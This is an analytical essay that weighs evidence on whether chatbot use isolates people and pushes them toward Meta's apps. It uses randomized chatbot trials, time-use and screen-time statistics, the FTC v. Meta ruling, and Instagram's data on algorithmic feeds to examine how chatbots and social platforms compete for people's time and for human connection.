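The experiment also measured what happens when one person stops using AI while everybody else continues. If a whole office stopped, people would have more questions for each other but might have less time to answer them. The effects of stopping for two weeks also may not be the opposite of the effects of using AI for two years. Even with these limitations, the experiment is good evidence that everyday AI use doesn't lead people to see more of each other, and weaker evidence that it leads them to see less of each other.

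### Trials that gave people a chatbot

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) randomly assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika, a popular AI companion, or to play word games such as Wordle. Participants were asked to do their task for at least ten minutes a day for three weeks, and 155 finished.

The two psychologists found no significant difference between the groups in loneliness or in social health, which they measured with questions about friendships and belonging. The groups also did not differ in how they thought the task had affected their relationships. A trial with 155 people can reliably detect only differences of about 0.45 standard deviations or more. It would usually miss an effect of 0.10, so these results do not necessarily contradict those of Zhao and colleagues.

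Guingrich and Graziano also asked people how much they wanted company, support and someone to talk to "right now", on a scale from 1 to 5. The Replika users averaged 1.95 after one week and 1.94 after two, compared with 1.46 and 1.49 for the game players. This is the closest any of these trials comes to directly supporting Thompson's second premise, that people want company more as they use AI more.

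This is still weak support. A score of 2 means "a little", so even the Replika users didn't want company very much. By the end of the third week, the difference was no longer significant. With several measures and several dates to compare, one or two differences could arise by chance. It might also be that the word games reduced the desire for company and Replika had no effect. And someone who wants company right now may be happy to get it from Replika, although only 14 of the 65 Replika users who answered a later survey had kept using it, compared with 40 of 65 game players who had kept playing.

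Guingrich and Graziano describe another finding that may support Thompson. In a five-week study by Chandra and colleagues (2025), people encouraged to use chatbots socially reported liking time with others more as the weeks went by. Neither study measured whether people spent more time with others.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, which did measure how much people socialised. Participants typed or spoke to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. After four weeks, they were slightly less lonely on average and also socialised slightly less. Thompson would predict more loneliness. But every participant used a chatbot, so a change of season or a holiday could have caused both trends.

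The heavier users were lonelier and socialised less, but average use was only 5.3 minutes a day, so the conversations can't have taken much time away from socialising. Something else, such as a bad month, more likely led some people both to chat more with AI and to go out less.

According to Fortune (2026), a much larger experiment by the Munich-based research network CESifo tracked 12,365 French adults for 28 days and found that talking to AI chatbots left people lonelier. They still thought the conversations had gone better than they would have with a human. The result agrees with what Zhao and colleagues found when they took AI away.

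### Companion users a year later

Zhang and colleagues followed people for much longer, surveying 1,182 Character.AI users and reaching 439 of them again about a year later. Those who used chatbots more intensively at the second survey spent less time with other people in person. The association was −0.17, where 0 would mean no relationship, so differences in chatbot use go with roughly 3 per cent of the variation in time spent with people. The association was −0.14 for using chatbots as companions and −0.15 for confiding in them.

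Zhang and colleagues interpret this as displacement, but their data can't show that anyone's time with others fell. Although the study lasted a year, they asked about in-person contact only in the second survey, using one question with six possible answers, from less than 10 minutes a day to more than three hours. The measure of chatbot use comes from the same survey. Losing a job, for example, could explain the link, since it could both reduce someone's contact with colleagues and leave more time for Character.AI.

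The sample had also changed. Almost 63 per cent of the original participants didn't return, mostly because they had left Prolific. Of those who returned, 52 per cent were single, compared with 41 per cent at the start. Zhang and colleagues corrected for the differences they knew about, and the association held when they left out the 108 people who had stopped using chatbots. The association is probably real, but we don't know which factor influences the other.

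### A decline that began before chatbots

Americans were spending more time alone long before these products existed. *Understanding the Growth of Solitary Leisure in the U.S* (2023) reports that working-age adults spent 58 minutes of leisure time alone each day in 1965 and 119 minutes in 2018. The share who spent at least five hours a day this way rose almost sixfold. Fewer people were married and more lived alone, but these changes explain only part of the increase.

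People were also talking less. In the 2000s, the psychologist Matthias Mehl and his colleagues estimated that people spoke about 15,900 words a day. When he and Valeria Pfeifer repeated the work with about 2,200 new participants from 22 studies carried out between 2005 and 2019, they got 12,700. *Are we talking less?* (Rajalakshmi, 2026), an interview with Mehl, reports that the number of words people spoke per day fell by 338 a year across those studies.

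That comes to about 4,700 fewer words a day over 14 years. Pfeifer puts the drop at 28 per cent, according to the Association for Psychological Science. Mehl's round figures show a drop from 16,000 to 12,700 words a day, or about a fifth.

The estimate doesn't depend on anyone's memory, because participants carried a device that recorded short stretches of sound at random. The original studies were about other topics, such as divorce, breast cancer and meditation, so participants had no reason to talk more or less to influence this result. But each year's figure comes from different people in different circumstances. If the later studies happened to recruit quieter people, the decline would look steeper than it was.

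Speech among under-25s fell by 452 words a year, compared with 314 among older people. In the time-use figures Pandey looked at, socialising also fell fastest among the young. Mehl doubts that phones and social media fully explain the decline, because older adults were also talking less. He thinks people have lost many small exchanges, such as asking a cashier for help or a stranger for directions. Satnavs and self-checkouts removed the need for these conversations, and chatbots may now be removing the need to ask colleagues and relatives questions.

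The data end in 2019, three years before ChatGPT appeared, so chatbots can't have caused this decline. It is harder to say whether they have sped it up. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2025) found that Americans averaged 35 minutes a day socialising in 2024, and that 30 per cent socialised on a given day. Both figures were the same in 2025, although chatbot use was growing quickly.

The survey result is only weak evidence that AI has no effect. If a third of Americans each spent three fewer minutes a day socialising because of AI, the national average would fall by one minute, which a survey of about 6,100 people would probably not detect. The Bureau of Labor Statistics also has no diaries for six weeks in autumn 2025, because a government shutdown stopped the interviews. Asking a colleague a question counts as work, so the survey would miss many of the exchanges that AI seems most likely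 to replace.

The long decline in time spent with others bears on Thompson's reasoning. If isolation reliably sent people out to look for company, we might expect that time to have recovered, and it hasn't. People may have come to want less company, or they may want it and find that everyone else is busy. They may also be looking for it on their phones. Pfeifer thinks that people now type some of the words they used to speak, and Mehl says that the total across all channels may even have risen. If so, some of the lost conversations have moved to services like Meta's WhatsApp.

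### Whether people act on an unmet want

People saw more of others during the break from ChatGPT, so for them AI was a substitute for contact. That counts against the view that using AI leads people to spend more time together. But they were also lonelier when they used it, which fits Thompson's view that AI isolates people and leaves them wanting more company.

His argument also depends on people acting on their loneliness, and the same experiment gives less support for that. The control group used AI as usual on 13 of the 14 days. If AI made them lonelier and loneliness made them seek company, the researchers' measurements of their contact would already include that effect. Yet they saw fewer people than the group without AI.

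Suppose AI removes five conversations from someone's week, and they start two new ones because they feel lonely. The experiment would show only the net loss of three. Lonely users may therefore have sought more contact, but any effort they made in person didn't fully replace what they had lost.

The effort might be small for several reasons. People don't miss a particular phone call that never took place, so they may feel vaguely lonely without knowing why. Loneliness can also discourage people from seeking company. Guingrich and Graziano cite research suggesting that chronically lonely people may distrust others more and feel less motivated to approach them, and that people who have been excluded sometimes avoid others to protect themselves.

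In one trial, wanting company was distinct from being lonely. Participants who wanted company at the start were more likely to see Replika as humanlike, but lonely participants were not. Researchers who measure only loneliness may therefore learn little about whether people are about to look for company.

People who do want company may also turn to whatever is easiest to reach, including a chatbot. Folk and Dunn found that emotionally isolated people later used chatbots more for company. Zhang and colleagues found that people who used Character.AI intensively at the start of the study were more likely to use it for companionship a year later. People who lack the company they want could therefore spend more time with AI, which would help Meta only if they chose Meta's chatbot.

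Finding someone to talk to may be a bigger obstacle than a lack of interest in talking. In the UBC trial of texting with a stranger, the researchers provided a willing partner, but someone at home with a chatbot has to find one.

Thompson's best reply is that these studies measured loneliness, friendships and time spent with people in person, while his claim is about what people do on Meta's apps. A lonely ChatGPT user might see fewer people in person but send more messages on those apps. None of the studies lists time on social networks as an outcome, so they don't rule this out.

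However, Zhao and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people who gave up social media did more with others offline. If AI users respond to loneliness by scrolling through Instagram, they may end up with even less company in person. Meta would gain from the extra hours, even though its apps would not give these users the connection they want.

### What evidence would support Thompson

A convincing study would randomly vary how much people use AI over several months and show that those who used it more came to want human company more and did more to get it. Researchers could measure the wish for company directly, as Guingrich and Graziano did, but with questions specifically about human company. To measure effort, they could count the calls each participant made and the messages and invitations they sent. Those a participant received would matter less, because they depend on how much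 friends want to see the participant.

The study would also need phone records that separate private messages and friends' posts from strangers' videos. If heavy AI users sent more messages to people they knew, that would strongly support Thompson. If they only watched more videos from strangers, the reason could be boredom or a wish to watch people without contact. If they wanted more company but spent the extra time with a chatbot, the result would favour his opponents.

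Such a study would have to be large. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two groups, researchers need about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

people in each group. For d = 0.3, that is about 175. For d = 0.1, the size of the loneliness effect that Zhao and colleagues found, it is nearly 1,570, or about 3,900 people in total if a fifth of them drop out. Surveying people repeatedly would reduce the number somewhat.

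Ideally, the researchers would assign whole groups of friends to use more or less AI, because one person's effort to meet won't succeed if all their friends are content with a chatbot. A simpler start would be to repeat the two-week break with more people and ask them to share their phones' screen-time records. If using AI leads people to turn to social networks for company, those who give it up should spend less time on Instagram and WhatsApp than those who keep using it.

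## How much time chatbots and social platforms take, and for what

Until someone runs such a study, we have to rely on user counts, surveys and estimates of screen time. These show how much time people spend on chatbots, what they use them for, and whether time spent on social networks has fallen as chatbot use has grown.

### Weekly, monthly and daily users

OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users, and Alphabet said in October that Google's Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users. Meta reported 3.6 billion daily users across all its apps for the second quarter, including 2 billion on Instagram. Meta's lead would be larger if all three companies counted daily users, because weekly and monthly totals include people who don't use a product every day.

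Suppose 28 people each open an app once every four weeks, all on different days. The app has 28 monthly users, 7 weekly users and 1 daily user. An app that 28 people open every day has 28 monthly, weekly and daily users. Both companies could truthfully report 28 monthly users, although people open the second app 28 times as often.

The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 American adults in February (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*). According to Pew's *About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily*, 24 per cent used a chatbot every day, 25 per cent used one less often, and 51 per cent never did. So only about half of chatbot users use one daily, and the share for any single chatbot is probably lower.

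We can't add the chatbot companies' totals together either, because someone who uses both ChatGPT and Gemini appears in two companies' figures. One in five AI users has more than one AI app, according to data from the analytics firm Apptopia reported by Fortune (2026). Meta's total avoids this double counting across its own apps by counting someone who uses both Instagram and WhatsApp as one person.

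### Minutes per day

Time is a better basis for comparison. The market research firm Sensor Tower estimates that the average user spends about 215 minutes a month on ChatGPT, 120 on Claude and 100 on Gemini (Huang, 2026, *State of AI 2026*). The software company Panto has collected average daily times for people who use social apps on Android phones.

| App | Minutes per user per day |
|---|---|
| TikTok | 97 |
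| Instagram | 73 |
| Facebook | 67 |
| ChatGPT | 7 |
| Claude | 4 |
| Gemini | 3 |

The chatbot figures are monthly totals divided by 30, so they include days when people didn't open the app. The social figures come from a secondary source that may count days differently. But Instagram's figure is about ten times ChatGPT's, so a modest error wouldn't change which is larger.

Some reported figures for chatbots are much higher. Fortune reported that Claude's users spent 34.7 minutes a day on it in January 2026, nearly nine times the figure in the table. That average covers only people who opened Claude that day. The two figures could both be right if people use Claude on three or four days a month, for about 35 minutes each day and 120 minutes in total. This comparison is rough because the estimates come from different firms and different months.

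The table also leaves out chatbot use in a web browser, which is probably more than half of the total. Sensor Tower (2026) projected that people worldwide would spend 36 billion hours in generative AI apps in the first half of 2026, or about 18 billion a quarter. It estimated that they spent 23 billion hours on AI websites in the first quarter. The website figure works out to about 21 minutes a visit and may include time when a tab was open but nobody was reading it.

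People spend about 41 billion hours a quarter on generative AI apps and websites combined. They spent nearly 2.5 trillion hours on social media apps in 2025, according to Sensor Tower figures in 9to5Mac, or about 625 billion a quarter. That is roughly 15 times as much time as they spend on generative AI, even without counting social media websites.

Some people use chatbots far more than average. In December 2025, the heaviest tenth of each app's users averaged 139 minutes a day on ChatGPT and 186 on Claude, up from 39 on Claude in June, counting only days when they used the app (Apptopia, 2026). Apptopia thinks such long sessions probably mean that people have built Claude into their work, in which case few of these hours would otherwise have gone to Instagram.

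According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), people send 50 per cent more ChatGPT messages a day six months after signing up than they did at first, and they have tried twice as many kinds of task.

### What people ask chatbots for

A 2025 study by OpenAI researchers sorted about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations by topic. Relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9 per cent of messages, and games and role-play 0.4 per cent, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. The Nightly's *ChatGPT’s most searched* reports that the largest category was practical guidance, such as how-to advice, at 28.3 per cent.

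At 1.9 per cent of 2.5 billion messages, relationships and personal reflection still account for about 48 million messages a day. The researchers sorted messages by topic rather than by what people got out of them. Someone who asks for help with an angry email to her sister may count under writing, even if she mostly wanted somebody to take her side.

The study gives less support to Thompson's expectation that AI companies will fight over work while Meta serves people "off the clock". In June 2025, 73 per cent of ChatGPT conversations had nothing to do with work, up from about half in June 2024. The study covered personal accounts, so it probably understates work use, but in most of these conversations ChatGPT was competing for people's own time.

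Surveys give higher figures for emotional uses because they count people instead of messages. Someone who confides in a chatbot twice a year counts in a survey but adds very few messages to a sample. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* shows that 42 per cent of American adults use chatbots to search for information, 25 per cent for fun, 10 per cent for emotional support or advice and 4 per cent for companionship. Since only about half of adults use chatbots, roughly one user in five has sought emotional support and one in twelve has sought company. These shares are close to the MIDiA figures that Kahlert reported.

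Young people use chatbots for emotional support more often than older people do. About one in five adults under 30 gets emotional support from a chatbot, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*. Another Pew survey, reported by Silberling (2026) in *About 12% of U.S. teens turn to AI for emotional support*, found that 57 per cent of American teenagers use AI to search for information and 54 per cent use it for schoolwork. Sixteen per cent use it for casual conversation and 12 per cent for emotional support or advice.

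Practical guidance, writing and looking for information were still the most common uses in summer 2026, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). The fastest-growing use was making and analysing images and other media, which made up 7.8 per cent of messages.

OpenAI also tracks messages that express views or feelings without asking for information or help, a category defined in its *Signals individual data* (2026). As a measure of company, this category would miss many conversations that serve that purpose. For example, if a man asks ChatGPT every night whether his girlfriend is losing interest, his messages would count as "asking" because he is asking for information.

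People sought personal guidance in about 6 per cent of a million conversations with Claude from March and April 2026, according to Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026). About 12 per cent of those, or 0.7 per cent of all the conversations, were about relationships. In 2025 Anthropic found that 2.9 per cent of conversations were emotional and that companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5 per cent, according to Business Ghana's *Low usage of AI for companionship*.

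The 2025 figure of 2.9 per cent and the 2026 figure of 6 per cent cannot be compared to show growth, because the later one includes questions about careers and money, whereas in 2025 Anthropic counted only personal exchanges that arose from emotional or psychological needs.

In Anthropic's data, 22 per cent of the people who asked Claude for guidance mentioned that they had looked for support elsewhere, for example from family, friends or professionals. The company acknowledges that its transcripts can't show whom people would have asked if Claude hadn't been there, so we can't tell from them whether Claude replaced conversations with other people.

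Few American adults say chatbots affect their relationships. In Pew's February survey, 6 per cent said chatbots help their relationships, 7 per cent said they hurt them, and 35 per cent said they do neither, according to Axios' *Match Group says singles want AI help* (2026). This fits the small effects in the experiments.

### Why companionship came top of a famous ranking

The opposite claim, that companionship is the main use of AI, comes from an April 2025 Harvard Business Review article that put "companionship and therapy" first, as Kantrowitz reported at the time. Grupo de Diarios América's *Los estadounidenses pasan más del doble de tiempo con asistentes virtuales* (2026) still repeated it in June 2026.

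Marc Zao-Sanders compiled the ranking by looking for descriptions of AI use in articles and on forums such as Reddit and Quora, and counting how often each use came up. He didn't sample conversations, so the ranking favours uses that people like to write about.

Suppose 10,000 people ask a chatbot for a recipe and 100 confide in one. If one in 5,000 of those who ask for recipes mentions it on a forum, and one in ten of those who confide does, a researcher reading the forum will find two posts about recipes and ten about confiding. Confiding will seem five times as common as asking for recipes, even though 100 times as many people asked for recipes.

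The ranking also depends on how broad each category is. It combines companionship and therapy into a single use but lists idea generation separately from other everyday tasks. If it had combined all practical help into one category, as OpenAI's researchers did with practical guidance, companionship might have ranked lower. The ranking may still be a fair guide to which uses mean the most to people who post about them, but it doesn't measure how AI users spend their time.

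### Hours on companion apps

Apps built for companionship have few users but take up a lot of time. Americans spent about 705 million hours on them in early 2026, up from 580 million in the first quarter of 2025, according to Sensor Tower estimates in DatingNews. Over the same period, time spent on dating and social discovery apps fell from 330 million hours to 280 million.

If the 705 million hours cover one quarter, as the 2025 figure does, they average 2.6 hours over three months for each of the roughly 270 million adults in the United States, or less than two minutes a day. If all the hours came from the 4 per cent of adults who told Pew they use chatbots for companionship, each would spend about 43 minutes a day on these apps. That is believable, especially since teenagers account for some of the hours.

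Readers may also see a figure of 6.7 billion hours for Americans in the same quarter. It fails this check, because the same 4 per cent would have to spend nearly seven hours a day on companion apps.

The share of the 705 million hours that involves companionship depends on what counts as a companion app, which Sensor Tower's public summaries of its report don't define. Appfigures, a rival firm, includes any app where people talk to made-up characters with their own personalities, according to Business Ghana's *AI companion apps on track*. Its examples are Replika, Character.AI, PolyBuzz and Chai. Rauh (2026) uses a narrower definition and studies only apps marketed as companions.

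The broader definition includes a lot of storytelling, and few of the Character.AI users whom Zhang and colleagues surveyed used it mainly for companionship. According to DatingNews, Sensor Tower found that about 12 per cent of Americans aged 18 to 24 had used a companion app in the previous three months, and only a third of those users wanted companionship from it.

Counting hours on companion apps also misses people who find companionship elsewhere, such as ChatGPT users who treat it as a friend. *Mapping the Parasocial AI Market* (2025) describes how xAI added AI characters to its general-purpose app Grok in July 2025, and the count presumably misses people who talk to them too.

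American companion apps gained 125 million hours in a year, while dating and social discovery apps lost 50 million. Even if all the lost hours went to companion apps, they would explain only two-fifths of the increase. Dating apps may have lost users for other reasons, such as people preferring to meet in person.

### Has social media peaked?

People aged 16 and over reported spending an average of 2 hours and 20 minutes a day on social platforms at the end of 2024, almost a tenth less than in 2022. The figures come from surveys by the research firm GWI in more than 50 countries, which the Financial Times used in an October 2025 article on whether the world had passed "peak social media". North America was the only region where time was still growing, according to Apptopia's *Americans’ Social App Usage Is Up. Its Share of Screen Is not*.

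Chatbots probably did not start that decline, because ChatGPT came out only in the last weeks of 2022 and took up little of people's time at first.

Estimates from phones, by contrast, show an increase. Panto reports Sensor Tower's finding that time on social media apps grew by about 5 per cent in 2025. Some of that growth came from new users. Across all apps, total time rose by 3.8 per cent but time per user by only 1.1 per cent, so the number of users must have grown by nearly 3 per cent. If social apps gained users at the same rate, time per person on them rose by about 2 per cent.

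The two results could both be right. GWI's figures stop at the end of 2024, and the growth Sensor Tower reported came in 2025. People may also have moved from social media websites to apps, which would raise app time without raising the total. Sensor Tower's *State of Web 2026* (2026) reports that time on the web fell by nearly 5 per cent in 2025, to 1.6 trillion hours. Phone data probably measure time more accurately than people's memories do, but they miss laptops and tablets.

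Time on social apps shows little sign of having peaked in the United States. Apptopia, which tracks a panel of American devices, found that daily time on these apps rose by 5.5 per cent in the second quarter of 2026. It had reached a record 2.91 hours in March, then fell for two months and partly recovered by July. The record is about five times as long as Americans spend socialising a day, according to the government's time-use survey.

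Social media use is furthest from peaking among the young. In a survey by S&P Global (2025), American adults in Generation Z reported spending 5.1 hours a day on social media in 2025, up from 4.5 in 2023, while millennials and older people reported cutting back slightly. Apptopia also finds that people aged 17 to 25 spend the most time on social apps, 39 per cent more than average, but that use grew fastest among people over 45 for most of the period since May 2025. The two sources may disagree about older users because S&P Global's respondents estimated their own hours, or because its comparison starts two years earlier.

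Meta's own figures are the most favourable. It told investors in July 2026 that time spent on Instagram had grown by a double-digit percentage in a year. It also said that time spent watching video on Facebook had grown by 9 per cent worldwide and more than 10 per cent in the United States and Canada.

Total time on social media could be flat despite these figures, since Instagram may have taken time from its rivals. The figures also cover all users together, so some of the growth may come from new users. For Facebook, Meta gave a number only for video. If people watch more clips and read fewer of their friends' updates, video time will rise faster than total time, and could rise even while the total falls.

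Meta has also put its own chatbot inside its social apps. Zuckerberg said that WhatsApp is the main place where people use Meta AI, and that the number of daily users had risen by 60 per cent since Meta rebuilt the assistant. Trackers that measure how long WhatsApp is open don't separate time spent with Meta AI from time spent talking to people, so as use of the assistant grows, time on Meta's apps will become a less reliable sign of human contact.

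### What chatbots replace

Social apps gained 108 billion hours of use worldwide in 2025 and AI apps gained 30.3 billion, according to Sensor Tower data in EMARKETER's *GenAI was 2025's fastest-rising app category*. This rules out the simplest version of the rival argument, that time on social networks is already falling because of chatbots, but social apps might have gained even more without AI.

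If every extra hour people recently spent with AI had come out of social apps, those apps would have lost about 2.6 per cent of their time. Sensor Tower's estimate of time spent in AI apps rose from 17.2 billion hours in the first half of 2025 to 36 billion in the first half of 2026, an increase of about 19 billion. Time on AI websites was growing by 41 per cent a year, which adds about 13 billion hours over six months. The total increase is about 32 billion hours, while people spend around 1,250 billion hours in social apps in half a year.

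The true loss is surely smaller, since people use AI for work and for searches they used to do elsewhere. A loss of 1 per cent would be hard to detect alongside the double-digit gains that Meta attributes to better recommendations.

Time spent on the web fell by more than 80 billion hours in 2025, which suggests that chatbots may be replacing some search and reading. The drop was far larger than the time AI apps gained, however, and Sensor Tower links it to mobile apps and to people doing more in person since the pandemic, so we can't attribute it to chatbots. Chatbots could also be replacing television, which none of these figures cover.

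In one worrying sign for Meta, social apps' share of Americans' phone time fell from 43.6 per cent in April 2026 to 41.4 per cent in July, according to Apptopia's panel. That was the largest three-month drop since the data began in January 2023. Time on social apps rose during part of that period, but total phone time rose faster. Apptopia attributes this to people using more apps and doing more things on their phones. Those apps probably include AI apps, but the analysis doesn't separate them from banking, maps or games.

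To find out what chatbots replace, researchers need to follow the same people before and after they start using one. Blank and colleagues did this with home computers. They found that online leisure rose, which is evidence against chatbots reducing it overall, but their data end in 2024 and exclude phones, where people do most of their scrolling. None of the AI experiments reports time on Instagram or Facebook, so the only evidence on those apps is aggregate trends.

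Total time on a platform can mask large changes in both directions among its users. Suppose a tenth of Instagram's users halve their time on it because they prefer a chatbot, while better recommendations lead everyone else to spend 17 per cent longer. Total time would still rise by 10 per cent, so Meta could report double-digit growth even though the people who use AI most had nearly half their old Instagram time free. Total time could also rise by the same amount if heavy AI users were the ones scrolling more, as Thompson would predict.

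The totals may become more informative as AI use grows. If AI time doubled every year from its present rate of about 164 billion hours, and social apps stayed at 2.5 trillion, AI would catch up in about four years. Recent growth seems slower. People spent 48 billion hours in AI apps in 2025, according to TechCrunch's *Consumers spent more on mobile apps than games in 2025*, which implies about 31 billion in the second half of the year. The 36 billion projected for the following six months is only 17 per cent higher, although the two reports may not count exactly the same apps. At that pace AI would catch up in eight or nine years, in the mid-2030s, which is the period that investors in Meta are worried about.

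## Whether social networks still supply human connection

People can spend hours on Instagram without any contact with each other. Thompson's third premise, that people who want company will look for it on social networks, therefore depends on whether those networks still provide it.

The best figures come from *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, a November 2025 ruling by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. In January 2025, Americans spent 17 per cent of their Facebook time and 7 per cent of their Instagram time viewing content from friends. If they used the apps for as long as the Android users in Panto's figures, that was about eleven minutes a day on Facebook and five on Instagram. They spent most of their time on both apps watching videos.

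Even those few minutes may be one-sided, as when someone looks at a friend's holiday photos without interacting with them. But the figures cover what people view, so they could miss conversations in private messages.

### How strangers' videos replaced friends' posts

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition law, accused Meta of monopolising the business of keeping up with friends and family online. Meta replied that people now used its apps much as they used TikTok and YouTube. Judge James Boasberg agreed, and Meta won partly because its users spent so little time on content from friends. Meta had a motive to understate that time, but Boasberg accepted the figures after a six-week trial in which the FTC argued against Meta's account.

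| | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Share of time spent on friends' content, early 2025 | 17 per cent | 7 per cent |
| Change in that share over two years | Down by almost a quarter | Down by more than a third |
| Change in the share spent on Reels | More than doubled | More than tripled |
| Friends' original posts, as a share of the main feed | Under 15 per cent | 5 per cent |
| Users who post to the main feed on a given day | About 1 in 20 | About 1 in 30 to 40 |

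Total time on Instagram was growing, so the minutes spent on friends fell less steeply than friends' share of total time. But total time would have had to grow by more than half in two years to keep those minutes constant.

Meta didn't cause all of this. Between 2011 and 2024, the share of Americans with a smartphone rose from 35 to 91 per cent, and many found they would rather text a group of close friends than post to a thousand acquaintances. Mobile data became fast and cheap enough for video, and algorithms got better at finding clips that would interest each person. Friend lists also became outdated. Someone who joined Facebook as a student may still get updates from people she met at a party 15 years ago but none from her current neighbours.

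TikTok, which arrived in the United States in 2018, showed that an app could do almost entirely without friends' posts. Meta copied it with Reels, first on Instagram in 2020 and then on Facebook. Meanwhile, people were becoming less willing to post in public, which left Meta with less to show their friends. Instagram staff wrote in an internal presentation that they were "running out" of such posts.

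This shortage is a problem for Thompson's argument. If using AI makes someone want more news of her friends, she can open Instagram more often. But her friends won't post more just because she does, so the app will show her strangers' videos instead.

### What people watch when they have a choice

Users tell Meta in surveys that they want to see more from their friends. Facebook tested this by putting 20 per cent more friends' content in some people's feeds and 20 per cent less in others'. Time on the app hardly changed in either group.

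Boasberg concluded that people don't want friends' posts as much as they say. The experiment does suggest that a few more posts from old acquaintances won't keep people on Facebook longer. But it also suggests that Facebook could show people more of their friends' posts, if there were enough of them, without people spending less time on the site.

Reels had a much larger effect. When Instagram withheld them from a randomly chosen group, everyone else spent almost 50 per cent more time on the app than that group. People with Reels also spent less time on the main feed, where friends' posts appear, so watching strangers' videos replaced some of the time they would have spent there.

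John List, an economist whom Meta hired as an expert witness, studied what people do instead of using Instagram. He tracked phone use by 6,000 people and paid some of them $4 for each hour they cut from their use of Facebook or Instagram. They cut it by about two-thirds. List then compared each app's share of the freed time with its earlier share of the person's time. A ratio of 1 would mean that the two shares were equal.

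Among people paid to avoid Instagram, the ratio was 2.7 for TikTok, 2.5 for YouTube, 2.4 for Facebook and 2.1 for Snapchat. Apart from the phone's web browser, nothing else was much above 1. Facebook and Snapchat offer contact with friends, but no dedicated messaging app stood out. We might expect one to if people had been opening Instagram mainly to keep in touch. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a two-minute conversation can matter a great deal to someone.

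Persuading people to post more doesn't necessarily help either. Feiner, a journalist who covered the trial, describes a Facebook experiment that got people to share more original content. They then opened the app less often and spent less time on it, and their score on Facebook's own measure of meaningful social interaction fell.

### Why engagement halves without the algorithm

In September 2026, Mosseri told journalists in Australia that engagement can fall by as much as 50 per cent without the algorithm, and that satisfaction also drops sharply (Constantin, 2026, *Instagram’s head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm*). The Australian government was planning to make platforms let users default to a chronological feed, which shows posts from the accounts they follow, newest first (Hutchinson, 2026, *Australia moves to enable algorithm opt-outs*).

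A chronological feed includes more than friends' posts, so this doesn't show that people prefer strangers to friends. Mosseri said that it gets "overwhelmed with content from companies, brands, and publishers". At the posting rate in the table, someone who follows 50 friends and 20 brands would get about 1.4 posts a day from her friends. If each brand posts three times a day, she would also get 60 posts from brands. Friends would then account for roughly 2 per cent of what she sees, and she may give up because the brands bore her.

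A feed showing only posts from her 50 friends would avoid that problem, but she would finish it in a minute. She would spend little time on the app even if she had learned everything she wanted to know and then called one of them. Time on an app is therefore a poor measure of how well it helps people keep in touch, though it is a reasonable measure of how well it entertains them.

Constantin adds that the Australian legislators see heavy engagement as the harm, so the outcome Mosseri warns of is the one they want. She also argues that brands post so much because the ranked feed rewarded them for it.

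The drop in satisfaction is harder to dismiss, since it suggests that many people wouldn't enjoy the alternative, but it is an average. Mosseri said that in earlier tests of a feed limited to accounts people follow, there was always "a sub-group of people who are happy" (Pulse Advertising, *Instagram is Favouring Algorithm-Based Feeds*, 2024). Those may be the people who come to Instagram for contact. Australia's plan could show how many people prefer such a feed, since they could keep it while everyone else switches back. The plan was still out for consultation in September (Hutchinson, *Instagram Chief warns against eliminating algorithms*, 2026).

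### From connection to entertainment in Thompson's script

Thompson acknowledges the turn to entertainment in his script but doesn't account for it in his conclusion. Early on, his Zuckerberg says that "when humans can connect to humans, they do". Later he admits he assumed "that connection was enough". By the time he predicts that AI will make Meta more essential, he has embraced its status as an "entertainment provider and ad purveyor", yet he bases the prediction on people's desire to connect.

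Thompson's argument depends on using "connect" in two senses. He expects AI to isolate people, meaning that they will lack mutual contact, but the entertainment he says Meta provides is mostly watching people. His conclusion would follow if people who lack company settle for watching strangers, or if using AI makes people want to watch each other more, but he doesn't argue for either.

A year earlier, he had also taken a much more negative view of Meta's videos. In Stratechery's *Facebook is Dead; Long Live Meta*, published after Meta's results for the second quarter of 2025, he wrote that pushing ever more short videos on people is "intrinsically isolating and contrary to social interaction", although he acknowledged that Meta had made them easier to share in group chats. He suggested that a pure social network might never have been a sustainable business.

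If Thompson was right both times, someone who feels isolated after an evening with a chatbot will open Instagram and become more isolated. Meta could still profit without supplying the connection its users lack, because people often return to things that don't satisfy them. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, for example, people became more inclined to seek AI companionship while enjoying it less.

### Watching people as an interest of its own

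Thompson could base his argument on people's liking for watching other people, rather than on contact, and say that AI can't satisfy it. His evidence suits this version better, since the students who clicked through Facebook's early profiles were mostly watching. Chess also supports it, because computers have beaten the best human players for decades, yet fans still follow human champions. They care who wins and how the players cope with the pressure. If people feel the same way about cooks, comedians and parents of twins, human creators will keep their audiences however good AI video becomes.

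But chess fans can see who is playing, whereas Instagram users often don't know whom they are watching. The newsletter article *Instagram is betting on the momentum, not the reaction* describes two people who make AI influencers, invented characters whose pictures and videos come from AI. Their accounts have 2.2 million followers combined, and commenters often can't tell that the characters aren't real. That is at most one follower for every 900 daily Instagram users, but it still shows that an AI character can attract a following on a service people supposedly use to watch each other.

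The AI account's following is evidence of different interests depending on what the followers believe. Those who think the woman lifting weights is real want to watch a human, and the account is benefiting from their mistake. Chen and colleagues similarly found that people tended to believe a person had made their favourite picture, even when AI had made it. Followers who know the woman is invented and watch anyway are evidence against Thompson, because his argument needs this interest to be one that only humans can satisfy.

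Researchers could separate the two groups by labelling some of these accounts as AI and seeing who leaves. Instagram created a rough version of this test when it started requiring AI accounts to identify themselves, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Instagram负责人莫塞里：公众对AI的不满未来几年或将持续加剧* (2026). Thompson's defence is strong if followers lose interest after an account adds the label and weak if they keep watching.

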